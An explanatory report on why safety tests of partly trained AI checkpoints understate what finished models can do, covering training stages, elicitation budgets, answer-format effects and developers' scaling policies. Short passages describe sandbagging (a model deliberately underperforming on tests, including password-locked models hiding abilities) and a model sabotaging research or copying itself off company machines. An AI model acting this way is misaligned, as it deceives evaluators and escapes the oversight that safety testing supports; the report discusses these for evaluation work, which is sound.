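# Why tests of partly trained AI models understate what the finished models can do

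## How a frontier model is trained and when it is tested

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Before releasing one, its developer usually tests it for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or to break into computer networks. Some developers also run these tests during training. A partly trained model tends to score lower than the finished one will, because it has not yet been trained to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. A developer who relies on the early score may therefore wrongly conclude that the finished model will be harmless.

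### From raw text to a working agent

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict how a stretch of text continues. Training changes the weights in many small steps, called updates.

Pre-training comes first and takes most of the computing power. The developer feeds in text from web pages, books, papers and code, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each update adjusts the weights so that the model gives the true next token a higher probability. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on the company's first reasoning model, describes a run of 30 trillion tokens on 8,192 chips. The size of each update depends on a setting called the learning rate. Developers raise it briefly at the start and then lower it slowly, so the model changes quickly at first and more slowly later. In the Microsoft run, the learning rate fell to a tenth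 of its peak. A fall to a hundredth is more common, but the company found that the smaller drop gave better results after reinforcement learning, two stages later.

Mid-training continues next-token prediction on selected data at a lower learning rate. Microsoft AI trained its model on another 3.55 trillion tokens in this stage, with more science, mathematics and code, and raised the amount of text the model can take in at once from about 16,000 tokens to about 262,000. The learning rate ended at one two-hundredth of its original peak. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), an account of a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports a mid-training mix of only 100 billion tokens, but one that deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later training. Microsoft's model had seen no reasoning traces when its reinforcement learning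 began. Two models at the end of mid-training can therefore differ considerably in how much the remaining training will change them.

At this point the model is a base model, meaning it has had no post-training. It has broad knowledge and predicts text well, but, as Microsoft AI put it, nothing has yet specified how it should behave, how it should tackle long tasks or how much computation to use on an answer. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions in the same style, because the text could plausibly be an exam paper.

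Post-training includes every later change to the weights. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers. From these the model learns the form of a conversation and learns to do the task it is given. Many developers then use preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Ettinger and colleagues used both before reinforcement learning and saw gains at each step.

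Reinforcement learning trains the model on scores for its own attempts instead of on example answers. For each mathematics problem, Microsoft AI sampled 128 attempts from the current model, checked each against the known solution and gave it a reward. It then rated each attempt by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 32 of the 128 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ignoring some smaller terms for length and language. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt rates about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The company dropped problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 80% of the time, because the model learns little from a group in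 which nearly all attempts get the same result. It also raised the limit on an attempt's length from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 during training, so the model learned to work on a problem for much longer.

Agent tasks use the same method over many steps. In the Microsoft set-up, the model gets an isolated copy of a real software project, a problem description, and separate tools for running commands and editing files. It reads, edits and runs code until it stops or hits a limit, and then a grader runs the project's tests. A base model has not practised such tasks.

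The order of these stages varies. Microsoft AI began reinforcement learning directly from the mid-trained model and trained three specialists: one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then merged them by fine-tuning one model on their outputs, and finished with another short round of reinforcement learning. RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* lists a similar pattern for DeepSeek V4 (April 2026), with more than ten specialists. With this approach, a specialist can acquire a skill like coding well before the merged model exists, so a tester who examines only the general-purpose model will detect that skill late.

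The last layer, the scaffold, changes no weights. It is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Agent training already needs a simple scaffold, a loop that reads the model's output, runs the command it contains, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The scaffold for the finished product usually comes at the end, and it can greatly improve performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, first succeeded on 5% of one class of memory errors in a test of exploiting software flaws. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model succeeded on 71% at the first attempt and on all of them when it had several attempts.

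### Checkpoints, and two meanings of "mid-training"

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at some point during training. Developers save checkpoints mainly because chips often fail in large runs, and the run then has to restart from a saved copy. Microsoft AI also saves the state of the optimizer (the routine that computes each update), the position in the data and the state of the random-number generators, so that training can resume exactly where it stopped. Most of the saving happens in a separate process while training continues, so a developer can test a copy without stopping the run.

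Each training stage starts from the endpoint of the one before, as it did in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that reran the later stages of the open model OLMo 2. The study saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates in mid-training and instruction tuning, every 500 in preference tuning and every 200 in reinforcement learning, so there are many points at which a model could be tested. Outsiders can seldom run such tests, because most developers who release weights release only the final ones. Ettinger and colleagues are an exception, having published all of Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints. Public experiments on partly trained models therefore rely on small open models.

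In this report, "checkpoint" always means saved weights. Some safety documents use the word to mean a milestone in ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since superseded, uses it for the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, which it treats as a milestone on the way to automated AI research.

"Mid-training" causes more confusion because it has two meanings. People who train models use it loosely for the stage described above. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pre-training and post-training, typically shorter than the first and longer than the second. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes better data, a changed learning-rate schedule and longer context. *A Survey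 on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes the stage's purpose, which is to improve mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long documents without losing general ability. In discussions of safety testing, the word can also mean "partway through training", so a "mid-training evaluation" might take place in the first week of pre-training or the last week of reinforcement learning. From here on, "mid-training" means the stage, and "test during training" means a test that a developer runs before training ends.

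### What the tests look for

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) defines a dangerous-capability evaluation as a test of whether an AI system is approaching, or has passed, a level of ability that could enable severe harm. The paper explains that such tests are indirect because testers cannot ethically check, for example, whether an amateur with an AI system can build a biological weapon. They can instead check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on how to synthesise a pathogen, and then have to infer from the result whether it could help build the weapon.

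An ordinary benchmark might contain the same questions as a dangerous-capability evaluation. But according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, a benchmark measures whether a model can do a task, while a dangerous-capability evaluation must assess how that performance changes a credible path to harm. Methods for these evaluations range from cheap to very expensive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes three: comparing a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe, testing for one skill that experts regard as the bottleneck in an attack, and simulating a large part of the attack with human volunteers. The first takes days. The second takes from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a level of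 concern.

That level of concern is called a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found thresholds of this sort in nine of the twelve company policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after deployment.

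To decide how often to test a model during training, a developer needs to measure how much it has improved since the last test. Raw computing power is a poor measure, because methods improve and the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Effective compute accounts for these better methods. Under Anthropic's 2025 definition, effective compute rises by a factor of K when performance on relevant tasks improves as much as it would have if the baseline model had been trained with K times as much compute. For example, with the figures in Anthropic's current policy, a developer that uses three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient increases effective compute ninefold.

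The compute factor can be counted directly, but the algorithmic factor has to be measured by experiment. Microsoft AI describes an experiment for measuring a closely related quantity, efficiency gain. The company trains a series of baseline models of increasing size and fits the curve L = A·C^(−α) + E, where L is the error in predicting held-out text, C is training compute, E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and α are fitted constants. If a new design reaches error L with compute C, the baseline would need compute of (A/(L − E))^(1/α) to reach the same error, and dividing that by C gives the efficiency gain. Between the second and fifth versions of the company's architecture, the gain was 1.69, which means the earlier design would need 69% more compute to match the later one.

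Both measures concern models before post-training, which is a limitation for early testing. The 2025 Anthropic policy required a full round of tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute. It also required one after six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding. The company said it counted these improvements by time because it had no metric for their effect.

### Why test before training ends

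For most products a test before sale is enough, because the danger is to the buyer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that a test just before release comes too late to prevent some harms from powerful AI, because a model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Someone may steal the weights. Employees may misuse the model for ideological or practical ends without anyone outside knowing it exists. A model that pursues goals its developers did not intend could also sabotage research or copy itself off the company's machines during internal use, or even during training.

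METR considers tests before release necessary, and the minimum it asks for is a test before widespread internal use, which could come after most of post-training. The risk of theft is a reason to test even earlier, because a thief who takes a base model can do the post-training himself. Post-training can be quick, and Ettinger and colleagues count about 9 days of it for Olmo 3, compared with about 47 for pre-training and mid-training together. In 2025, Anthropic left a margin in its assessments for improvements that someone else might make to a stolen model.

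Some risks do not need an early test. The Frontier Model Forum points out that misuse by people with few resources generally requires wide release, so a developer can deal with it closer to launch. It reserves earlier attention for autonomous action, deception that could undermine the tests, and abilities that a sophisticated adversary might steal.

Another reason to test during training is that a developer can only pause a run that is still going. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if a model required stricter security than the company could yet provide, the company would monitor the abilities of later models during pre-training and pause training of any that matched or exceeded it. Anthropic could not apply this rule without measuring abilities during the run. METR notes that training is harder to undo than use. Taking a model offline ends the risk from its users, but after a training run stops,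 the weights still exist and someone can steal them. The developer therefore has to pause before the model gains the dangerous ability. There is also little time for testing. On Olmo 3's schedule, a two-week assessment that began at the end of mid-training would have produced its results after the finished model was ready.

So the developer has to test the model early, although the Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark may not be informative until after fine-tuning. The test measures the model as it is now, but the decision about whether to continue training, and with what security, concerns what the model will become.

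## Present performance, elicited capability and reachable capability

A checkpoint's score depends on elicitation, the tester's effort to get the model's best performance by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation behind it is only a claim about a test set-up. The developer is also still training the model, which will raise the score further.

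### Three scores for one checkpoint

Present performance is the score the checkpoint gets with whatever prompt and tools the tester used. Elicited capability is the best score anyone could get from the checkpoint within a stated budget for elicitation. Reachable capability is the score the model will have after the developer's full post-training. If the developer saved the checkpoint during pre-training, reachable capability also includes the effect of the remaining pre-training.

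Write P for present performance, E for elicited capability and R for reachable capability. The total underestimate is then the sum of two gaps:

R − P = (E − P) + (R − E)

E − P is the elicitation gap, and R − E can be called the remaining gap. Suppose a base model solves 20% of the tasks in a hacking test. After light fine-tuning, and with access to a command line, it solves 45%. Months later, the finished model solves 70%. The first test understated the finished model's score by 50 percentage points, of which 25 were elicitation gap and 25 were remaining gap. With a larger budget, the tester might have reached 60% instead of 45%, making the gaps 40 and 10 points. The total is the same, but the size of the elicitation gap is defined only for a stated budget.

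Testers can measure only P directly. Their best result is a lower bound on E, because another method might have worked better with the same resources, and R is a forecast until training ends. R is not a ceiling, because people have drawn unsuspected abilities out of models long after release, as *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes. The remaining gap can even be negative, since a checkpoint fine-tuned for one task may do better at it than a finished model trained for thousands of tasks.

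In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a philosophical basis for separating present performance from elicited capability. They imagine an expert who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but makes mistakes in a badly lit room, without having lost the ability. They say a model has an ability if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". They define trying by behaviour, so a model is trying to add two numbers if its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. But their definition doesn't limit how long a tester may search for the right conditions, so a practical definition needs to add a limit.

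### Fixing the budget

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, gave an early definition of capability. Under it, a model is capable of a task if prompting brings the ability out, or if fine-tuning does so with much less data than pre-training used. Developers and evaluators have since tried to be more specific than "much less".

METR's guidance to evaluators asks for a score that reflects what the model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". METR sorts failures by how easy they are to fix rather than putting a figure on that enhancement. It calls a failure spurious if a little training data, better scaffolding or a bug fix would remove it on nearly every task. Examples are a refusal, a badly formatted command, or an answer submitted unchecked with most of the token allowance unused. The tester repairs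 these failures or counts the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical point, the tester tries to correct this on practice tasks but counts the failure if it recurs in the real test. This works well for a tester with time to read transcripts, though two testers could easily disagree about a particular failure. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

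The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) placed a model in a higher risk class if it could do certain dangerous things immediately, or with post-training techniques costing less than 1% of the total training cost. The company considered the best techniques it knew of, including fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use and prompting. For a $200 million training run, the limit would be $2 million.

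That is much less than a developer may spend on its own post-training. If every day of Olmo 3's training had cost the same, 1% of the total would have paid for about 13 hours of its nine-day post-training. A tester who followed the 1% rule could have measured elicited capability correctly and still gotten a result far below reachable capability. The rule also ties the testing budget to the developer's spending, which doesn't determine how much a thief could spend. Anthropic later dropped the rule.

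OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that tests should approximate the full capability that the adversary in the company's threat model could extract. Testers use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If the company plans to release the weights, they also fine-tune the model. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound, because elicitation methods keep improving. This wording may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

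A budget based on the attacker can still be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave another developer's framework 75% for a similar rule, which matched elicitation to attackers' resources, but called for more detail on those resources. OpenAI's approach is probably the best of the three, because it ties the budget to the people who might cause the harm. But the score is reproducible only if the tester also states how much money, time, skill and data the attacker has.

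### Which score matters for which threat

Suppose the developer's capability threshold in the invented example is 60%. Present performance (20%) and elicited capability (45%) are below it, and reachable capability (70%) is above it. Whether the developer already needs stronger safeguards depends on the threat it is concerned about.

A thief who takes the weights can fine-tune away the refusals and add any scaffold, so the risk depends on elicited capability at the thief's budget. Anthropic gave theft as its reason for measuring a model's underlying knowledge and abilities regardless of safety training. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that for such a measurement to be high enough, the red team (testers who play the attacker) must be at least as capable as the attackers it stands in for. A red team of 100 full-time contractors is probably stronger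 than the likely pool of lone terrorists, but it is not stronger than a state, which could afford to do all of the post-training itself. Against a state, the developer should therefore plan for reachable capability, even if the developer stops the training run.

Theft is also hard to plan for because elicitation methods improve. When a better method appears, a developer can retest a model on its own servers and add safeguards if the model proves more dangerous than earlier tests showed, but it cannot do anything about a stolen copy.

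Users of the product get the finished model with its safeguards, never the checkpoint, and can usually change only the prompt and the scaffold. Reachable capability and the effectiveness of the safeguards both matter here. For this reason, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies test models both with and without safeguards. A model that has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them may be acceptable behind a restricted interface, but not as a download. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model, which puts those customers closer to the thief's position, because attackers can readily get past the moderation on these services.

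Reachable capability matters even without an attacker, because the developer is about to spend its whole post-training budget on the model. An elicited score of 45% offers little reassurance if the next few months of training will take the model to 70%. The developer should therefore base its decision to start post-training on reachable capability.

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in 2026. Its 2025 framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the highest threshold, Critical, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* confirmed this on September 1. Later that month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called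 for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

Present performance matters mainly for judging what the checkpoint might do in its current state, for example when employees use it or when it runs code during its own reinforcement learning.

### Hard cases

A base model may know the answers to an exam but respond to each question by writing another question. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, it is not trying to answer. A few solved examples in the prompt may get it to try. A prompt that makes it reason step by step instead raises its chance of success once it tries. Changing a tiny fraction of the weights can also elicit what the model can do. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters (individual weights) could close up to half of the gap between a pre-trained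 model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Language models have billions of parameters, so this kind of shortfall counts as an elicitation gap under any sensible elicitation budget.

A tester can also raise the score by teaching the model. If the fine-tuning data include the test answers, the model may repeat them and be unable to answer anything else. The tester can detect this by changing the questions. The result is harder to interpret if the tester trains the model on other questions from the same field and the model learns the field. Its score on new questions then rises, but it is unclear whether the checkpoint had the ability before. The starting score cannot show which is true, because a model with a latent ability and a model without it can start from the same score, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*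 (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Donoway and colleagues propose a measure of how much a model learns from fine-tuning that carries over to new questions. They call it excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Here ℓ₁ is the model's surprise, in bits, at the correct answer to the first training question just before it trains on that question, and ℓ₂ to ℓₙ are the same measure for the later questions. L is the fully trained model's average surprise at the answers to new questions. A model that guesses among four options has a surprise of 2 bits per answer. Suppose fine-tuning lowers this to 0.2 bits on new questions. If the whole drop comes after five examples, EDL is 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits, which suggests that the model already had the ability. If surprise falls steadily over 1,000 examples, EDL is about 1,000 × 0.9 = 900 bits, and the model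 has probably learned something new. If the model only memorised the training answers, its surprise at new questions is still 2 bits and EDL is about zero. *Bits That Count* applied the measure to several families of real models and found that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that one example was sometimes enough for elicitation.

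Some definitions of capability leave out abilities that a model has to be taught. The Codex paper counted only techniques that bring out what is already there, and *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) classes an ability as absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. For assessing risk, it is more useful to define capability by what a model can be made to do within a given budget, because a thief who can afford the training ends up with a dangerous model whether the training brings out an existing ability or teaches a new one. The distinction still helps in estimating who can afford the training. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent ability, while teaching a new one is harder and its difficulty is more predictable. A score measured after teaching can also overstate the risk if the tester used data that the attacker could not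 get, such as confidential laboratory protocols, so the budget should limit data as well as money.

Other skills depend on a tool that nobody has built yet. Before the Naptime scaffold existed, no tester could have measured how much it raised GPT-4 Turbo's score. Anthropic's 2023 rule covered techniques the company then knew of, and OpenAI's rule covers currently available scaffolds, so neither would have included the increase. METR's wording might have, if a moderate amount of engineering could have produced the tool. The simplest solution is to put a date on the budget. Elicited capability then covers tools that exist on that date or that the tester can build within the budget, and the developer makes a separate allowance for later inventions. It also helps to state the condition, as OpenAI did when it described what Astra could do "with the right tools and access".

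### Refusals, noise and deliberate underperformance

Low scores have other causes too, and these need different remedies.

Refusals mostly come from post-training. A finished model may decline a question about pathogens that an earlier checkpoint would have answered, which can make it look less capable than the checkpoint. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training changes how often a model tries a harmful task, but usually not how often it succeeds when it tries. Developers can avoid the problem by testing a helpful-only version, which they train to comply with every request. Bowen and colleagues point out that this version may not exist as a stage of training, because developers often train helpfulness and refusal together, in which case the developer has to make one specially. The 70% in the invented example should come from a helpful-only version, or the comparison with the checkpoint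 will be misleading.

Sampling noise can move a score up or down. If a model solves 20 of 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so its true success rate could easily be 15% or 25%. Testing more tasks would reduce this error but not the elicitation gap. A single failure is weak evidence that a model can't do a task, since *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists accidental instability, ambiguous wording and faults in reading the answer among the possible causes. But if the grading software misreads every answer because a base model doesn't use the expected format, the error always lowers the score and is part of the elicitation gap.

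A single success is weak evidence too. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) excludes lucky guesses by counting a model as able to do a task only if its chance of success is above a set minimum. The right minimum depends on the threat. An attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. That may be enough if the attacker can recognise the success and the failures do the attacker little harm.

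Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines it as an ability and tendency to respond to tests in a way that differs significantly from performance under real conditions. A base model can score badly without sandbagging because it has not learned to follow instructions, and it fails at harmless tasks as well. Redwood Research points out that a sandbagging model might underperform on only a few strategically important tasks, in which case general training in helpfulness could leave the behaviour in place. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task is more likely to remove it, but this can fail if the model sandbags on the test tasks and not on the training tasks. To see which elicitation techniques work, Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities. If a developer cannot overcome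 sandbagging, OpenAI's framework suggests replacing the measured score with a conservative upper bound.

### Whether enough training makes every capability reachable

One objection is that these definitions are empty, because a model can acquire almost any ability with enough training. A network with random weights would also become the finished model if the developer trained it on the same data and chips, but nobody would call that network capable of hacking. Harding and Sharadin partly agree. They think fine-tuning a model differs only in degree from training a new one that starts from the old weights, so they treat the fine-tuned model as a new model. But they also think success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the original model had the ability, and they suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the compute required.

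A stated budget makes that suggestion usable. With 1% of the training cost, the random network would still score near zero, while the checkpoint in the example might score 45%. Reachable capability is also limited, because it covers only the training that the developer plans to do. The choice of budget is still somewhat arbitrary, and it can change the conclusion. If a model would cross the capability threshold at 1.2% of the training cost, a test at 1% would be falsely reassuring. Reporting scores at several budgets, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, can reduce this risk. A score that levels off well below the threshold is much better evidence of safety than one that is still rising at the largest budget.

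## Why a checkpoint scores below the finished model

A checkpoint can have the knowledge to answer a question but score zero because it has not learned to answer in the form the test expects. A tester can often fix this with little effort, so it mostly contributes to the elicitation gap. Other causes mostly contribute to the remaining gap, because only further training removes them. For example, the learning rate may still be high, or the model may not yet have seen the selected data that comes late in training.

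### Instructions and answer format

Software scores most benchmarks by looking for an answer in an expected form, such as one of three words or a number on the last line, and comparing it with the correct answer. If a base model gives the correct answer within a sentence instead, the software marks it wrong.

In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) tested OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, before and after fine-tuning. One test gave the model two sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The fully pre-trained base model scored 0% when it wrote its answers freely, and 32.7% when the researchers instead took whichever of the three permitted labels it gave the highest probability. After fine-tuning, it scored about 79% by either method. Guessing among three labels gives about 33%, so reading the base model's probabilities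 solved the format problem but revealed no ability to do the task.

Sometimes a model scores low only because of the format of its answers. In small trial runs for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained the model on conversations that contained special markers for the start and end of each turn. It scored 0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 49% when the same data had no markers. The model had begun to put the markers in its answers, so the scoring software could no longer read them. Reading a few of the answers would have revealed the fault. When the markers in the training data were spelled out as ordinary text, the model scored 46%.

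The model also learns some question formats much later than others. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) traced when a model became competent at answering questions about the same facts in several formats. It could complete sentences by update 70,000, answer open questions by 85,000 and handle multiple choice by 99,000. It could not handle multiple-choice questions with a negation until update 868,000, or judge whether a statement was true until a later training stage. A tester who used negated questions at update 500,000 could have concluded that the model lacked facts it had long been able to supply by completing a sentence. This matters for dangerous-capability tests, many of which are multiple-choice exams.

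Once a model has learned the format a task requires, format explains less of the gap between its score and the finished model's. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 on writing instructions for everyday tasks, such as selling a share in a jointly owned flat. Format errors, such as repeated steps or the wrong number of steps, fell early in pre-training and then levelled off, while the share of instructions that would work kept rising.

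### Abilities that appeared only after fine-tuning

Sun and Dredze also looked for progress that tests of a base model miss. They fine-tuned eight OLMo-1B checkpoints, from update 1,000 to the end of pre-training, separately on four tasks: summarising news, writing questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and detecting paraphrases. Each task had 6,000 training examples. They also gave each checkpoint general instruction tuning. The study used 18 datasets, with four solved examples in each prompt.

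Before fine-tuning, the base model improved on some datasets early in pre-training and then levelled off. One was HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Its score stayed flat throughout pre-training on other datasets, including the sentence-inference test, the news summaries and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

Fine-tuning raised scores a great deal on the datasets where the base model had not improved during pre-training, and it raised them more at later checkpoints. It added almost nothing where the base model had already improved. The average gain, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.06 at update 1,000, 0.15 at update 18,000 and 0.30 at update 505,000, after which it stayed between 0.26 and 0.30. The model had therefore improved during pre-training in a way that its scores before fine-tuning did not show. A developer should expect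 a higher score after post-training, whether the model had acquired the skills or had only become quicker to learn them.

The 2024 study's main model is very small by current standards, and the researchers tested only the final version of the larger Llama 3 8B. Still, Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Olmo 3 7B. They gave checkpoints from different points in pre-training the same fine-tuning on example instructions, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning added 3.4 to 5.4 points at every checkpoint. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to a checkpoint 10% of the way through pre-training and 20.3 points to the last one. A developer therefore can't correct an early score by adding a fixed number of points.

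Fine-tuning can also lower scores. When Sun and Dredze fine-tuned models to classify text, the models' scores on generating text fell by an average of 61%. A tester who fine-tunes a checkpoint for one kind of test and reuses it for another may therefore get a lower score on the second.

### Training on the test task

Many developers now give a model practice at test-like questions well before post-training. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating, in which the training data include the test questions themselves. They compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion weights, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. To separate the effect of practice from that of computing power, they fitted this equation:

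A = α·max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is pre-training compute and r is the accuracy from guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches cₑ, then rises with slope α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers began to report this practice, and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore how much more accurate the newer models are at equal compute.

The lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead fell to half a point on both and was no longer statistically significant. They also produced a similar lead among the older models by fine-tuning only some of them, and removed it by fine-tuning them all.

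The multiple-choice results are harder to explain as a gain in knowledge than the mathematics results, since 600,000 problems could teach mathematics as well as the form of the test. Two other tests, HellaSwag and ARC (a set of school science questions), normally use a "cloze" method. The software calculates how probable the model finds each possible answer as a continuation of the question and takes the most probable, so the model never has to pick a letter. Scored this way, older and newer models did about equally well at equal compute. When the researchers listed the same answers as lettered options, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Switching MMLU from lettered options to cloze removed their lead on that test. The newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

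An early checkpoint of a current model, much like the older models in this study, has had little of the practice at answering questions that the finished model will have. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately kept question-and-answer and chat data out of Olmo 3's main pre-training run and saved them for later stages, partly because such data have an outsized effect on test scores.

### Steady progress behind a flat score

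Practice also revealed, in much smaller models, an ability that had seemed to appear suddenly in large ones. The older models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study scored at chance on MMLU until pre-training compute reached about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After the models were fine-tuned on 64,000 examples, scores began to rise at about 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, some 23 times less.

Exact-match scoring, which gives credit only for a completely correct answer, can create the same impression. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5. The chance of producing the whole answer is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. That chance rises to only 2.8% if the probability per token is 0.7, but to 35% if it is 0.9. The two improvements per token are equally large, but the first barely changes the score and the second looks like a sudden jump in ability. The negative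 log probability of the correct answer, measured in bits, falls much more evenly, from 10 to 5.1 to 1.5.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem if the software counts only the model's top choice. The probability of the right option might rise from 5% to 30%, but the model gets no credit while a wrong option is at 40%.

For small experiments, Ettinger and colleagues measure bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 log of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. This measure shows progress in mathematics and code while accuracy is still at chance. A tester who sees 0% on a dangerous task can use it to check whether the model is getting closer to solving it, provided the task has a written solution.

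Measures based on probability can mislead too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried the Brier score, which averages the squared errors in the model's probabilities, and MMLU scores still jumped suddenly. This is probably because a model that hasn't learned to use lettered options spreads its probability over the letters even when it knows the answer. Scores rose more smoothly with the cloze method. Chang and colleagues ranked checkpoints in two ways, by the probability they gave to a reference set of instructions and by the quality of the instructions they wrote. The rankings agreed closely for the smallest model (a correlation of 0.97) but only weakly for Olmo 2 32B (0.23). One reason may be that a good model can find a way to do the task that differs from the reference.

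### Tools and tasks with many steps

A base model has further problems when a test requires it to act. It may surround a command with prose that the scaffold can't interpret. It may also write the command's output itself and continue from that invented result. Training on agent tasks corrects these habits, but it comes near the end of the training process.

A long task may not fit into an early checkpoint's input. Olmo 3 could take in 8,192 tokens until the last stage before post-training, when Ettinger and colleagues raised the limit to 65,536. The output of a few commands can easily fill 8,192 tokens, and the model's input then no longer includes everything it has already tried.

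Small faults also compound over a long task. If a model completes each step with probability p, and every step must succeed, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. A model that is 90% reliable per step therefore completes a 20-step task 12% of the time, while one that is 98% reliable completes it 67% of the time. If most of a checkpoint's failures are badly written commands, a modest amount of post-training could raise its per-step reliability by that much.

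This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Suppose the 90% model notices half of its failed steps and tries each of those once more. Its reliability per step rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.945, and its success rate on 20-step tasks from 12% to 32%. Failures may also cluster. If the model fails at every step of one task in ten and never fails on the others, it still averages 90% reliability per step, but it completes 90% of tasks. A tester therefore can't calculate a model's success rate on long tasks from its results on short ones alone. Longer tasks are still harder in practice. For every model that Chang and colleagues examined, the number of steps was the best predictor of failure, although those models only had to write the steps, not carry them out.

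### A learning rate that is still high

While the learning rate is high, random quirks of the text used for one update can move the weights a long way, so they hover around a good setting without reaching it. In a simple mathematical model with a bowl-shaped error curve and random noise in every update, the extra error this causes is roughly proportional to the learning rate. Lowering the rate lets the weights settle closer to that setting, so scores can rise even if the model learns little new.

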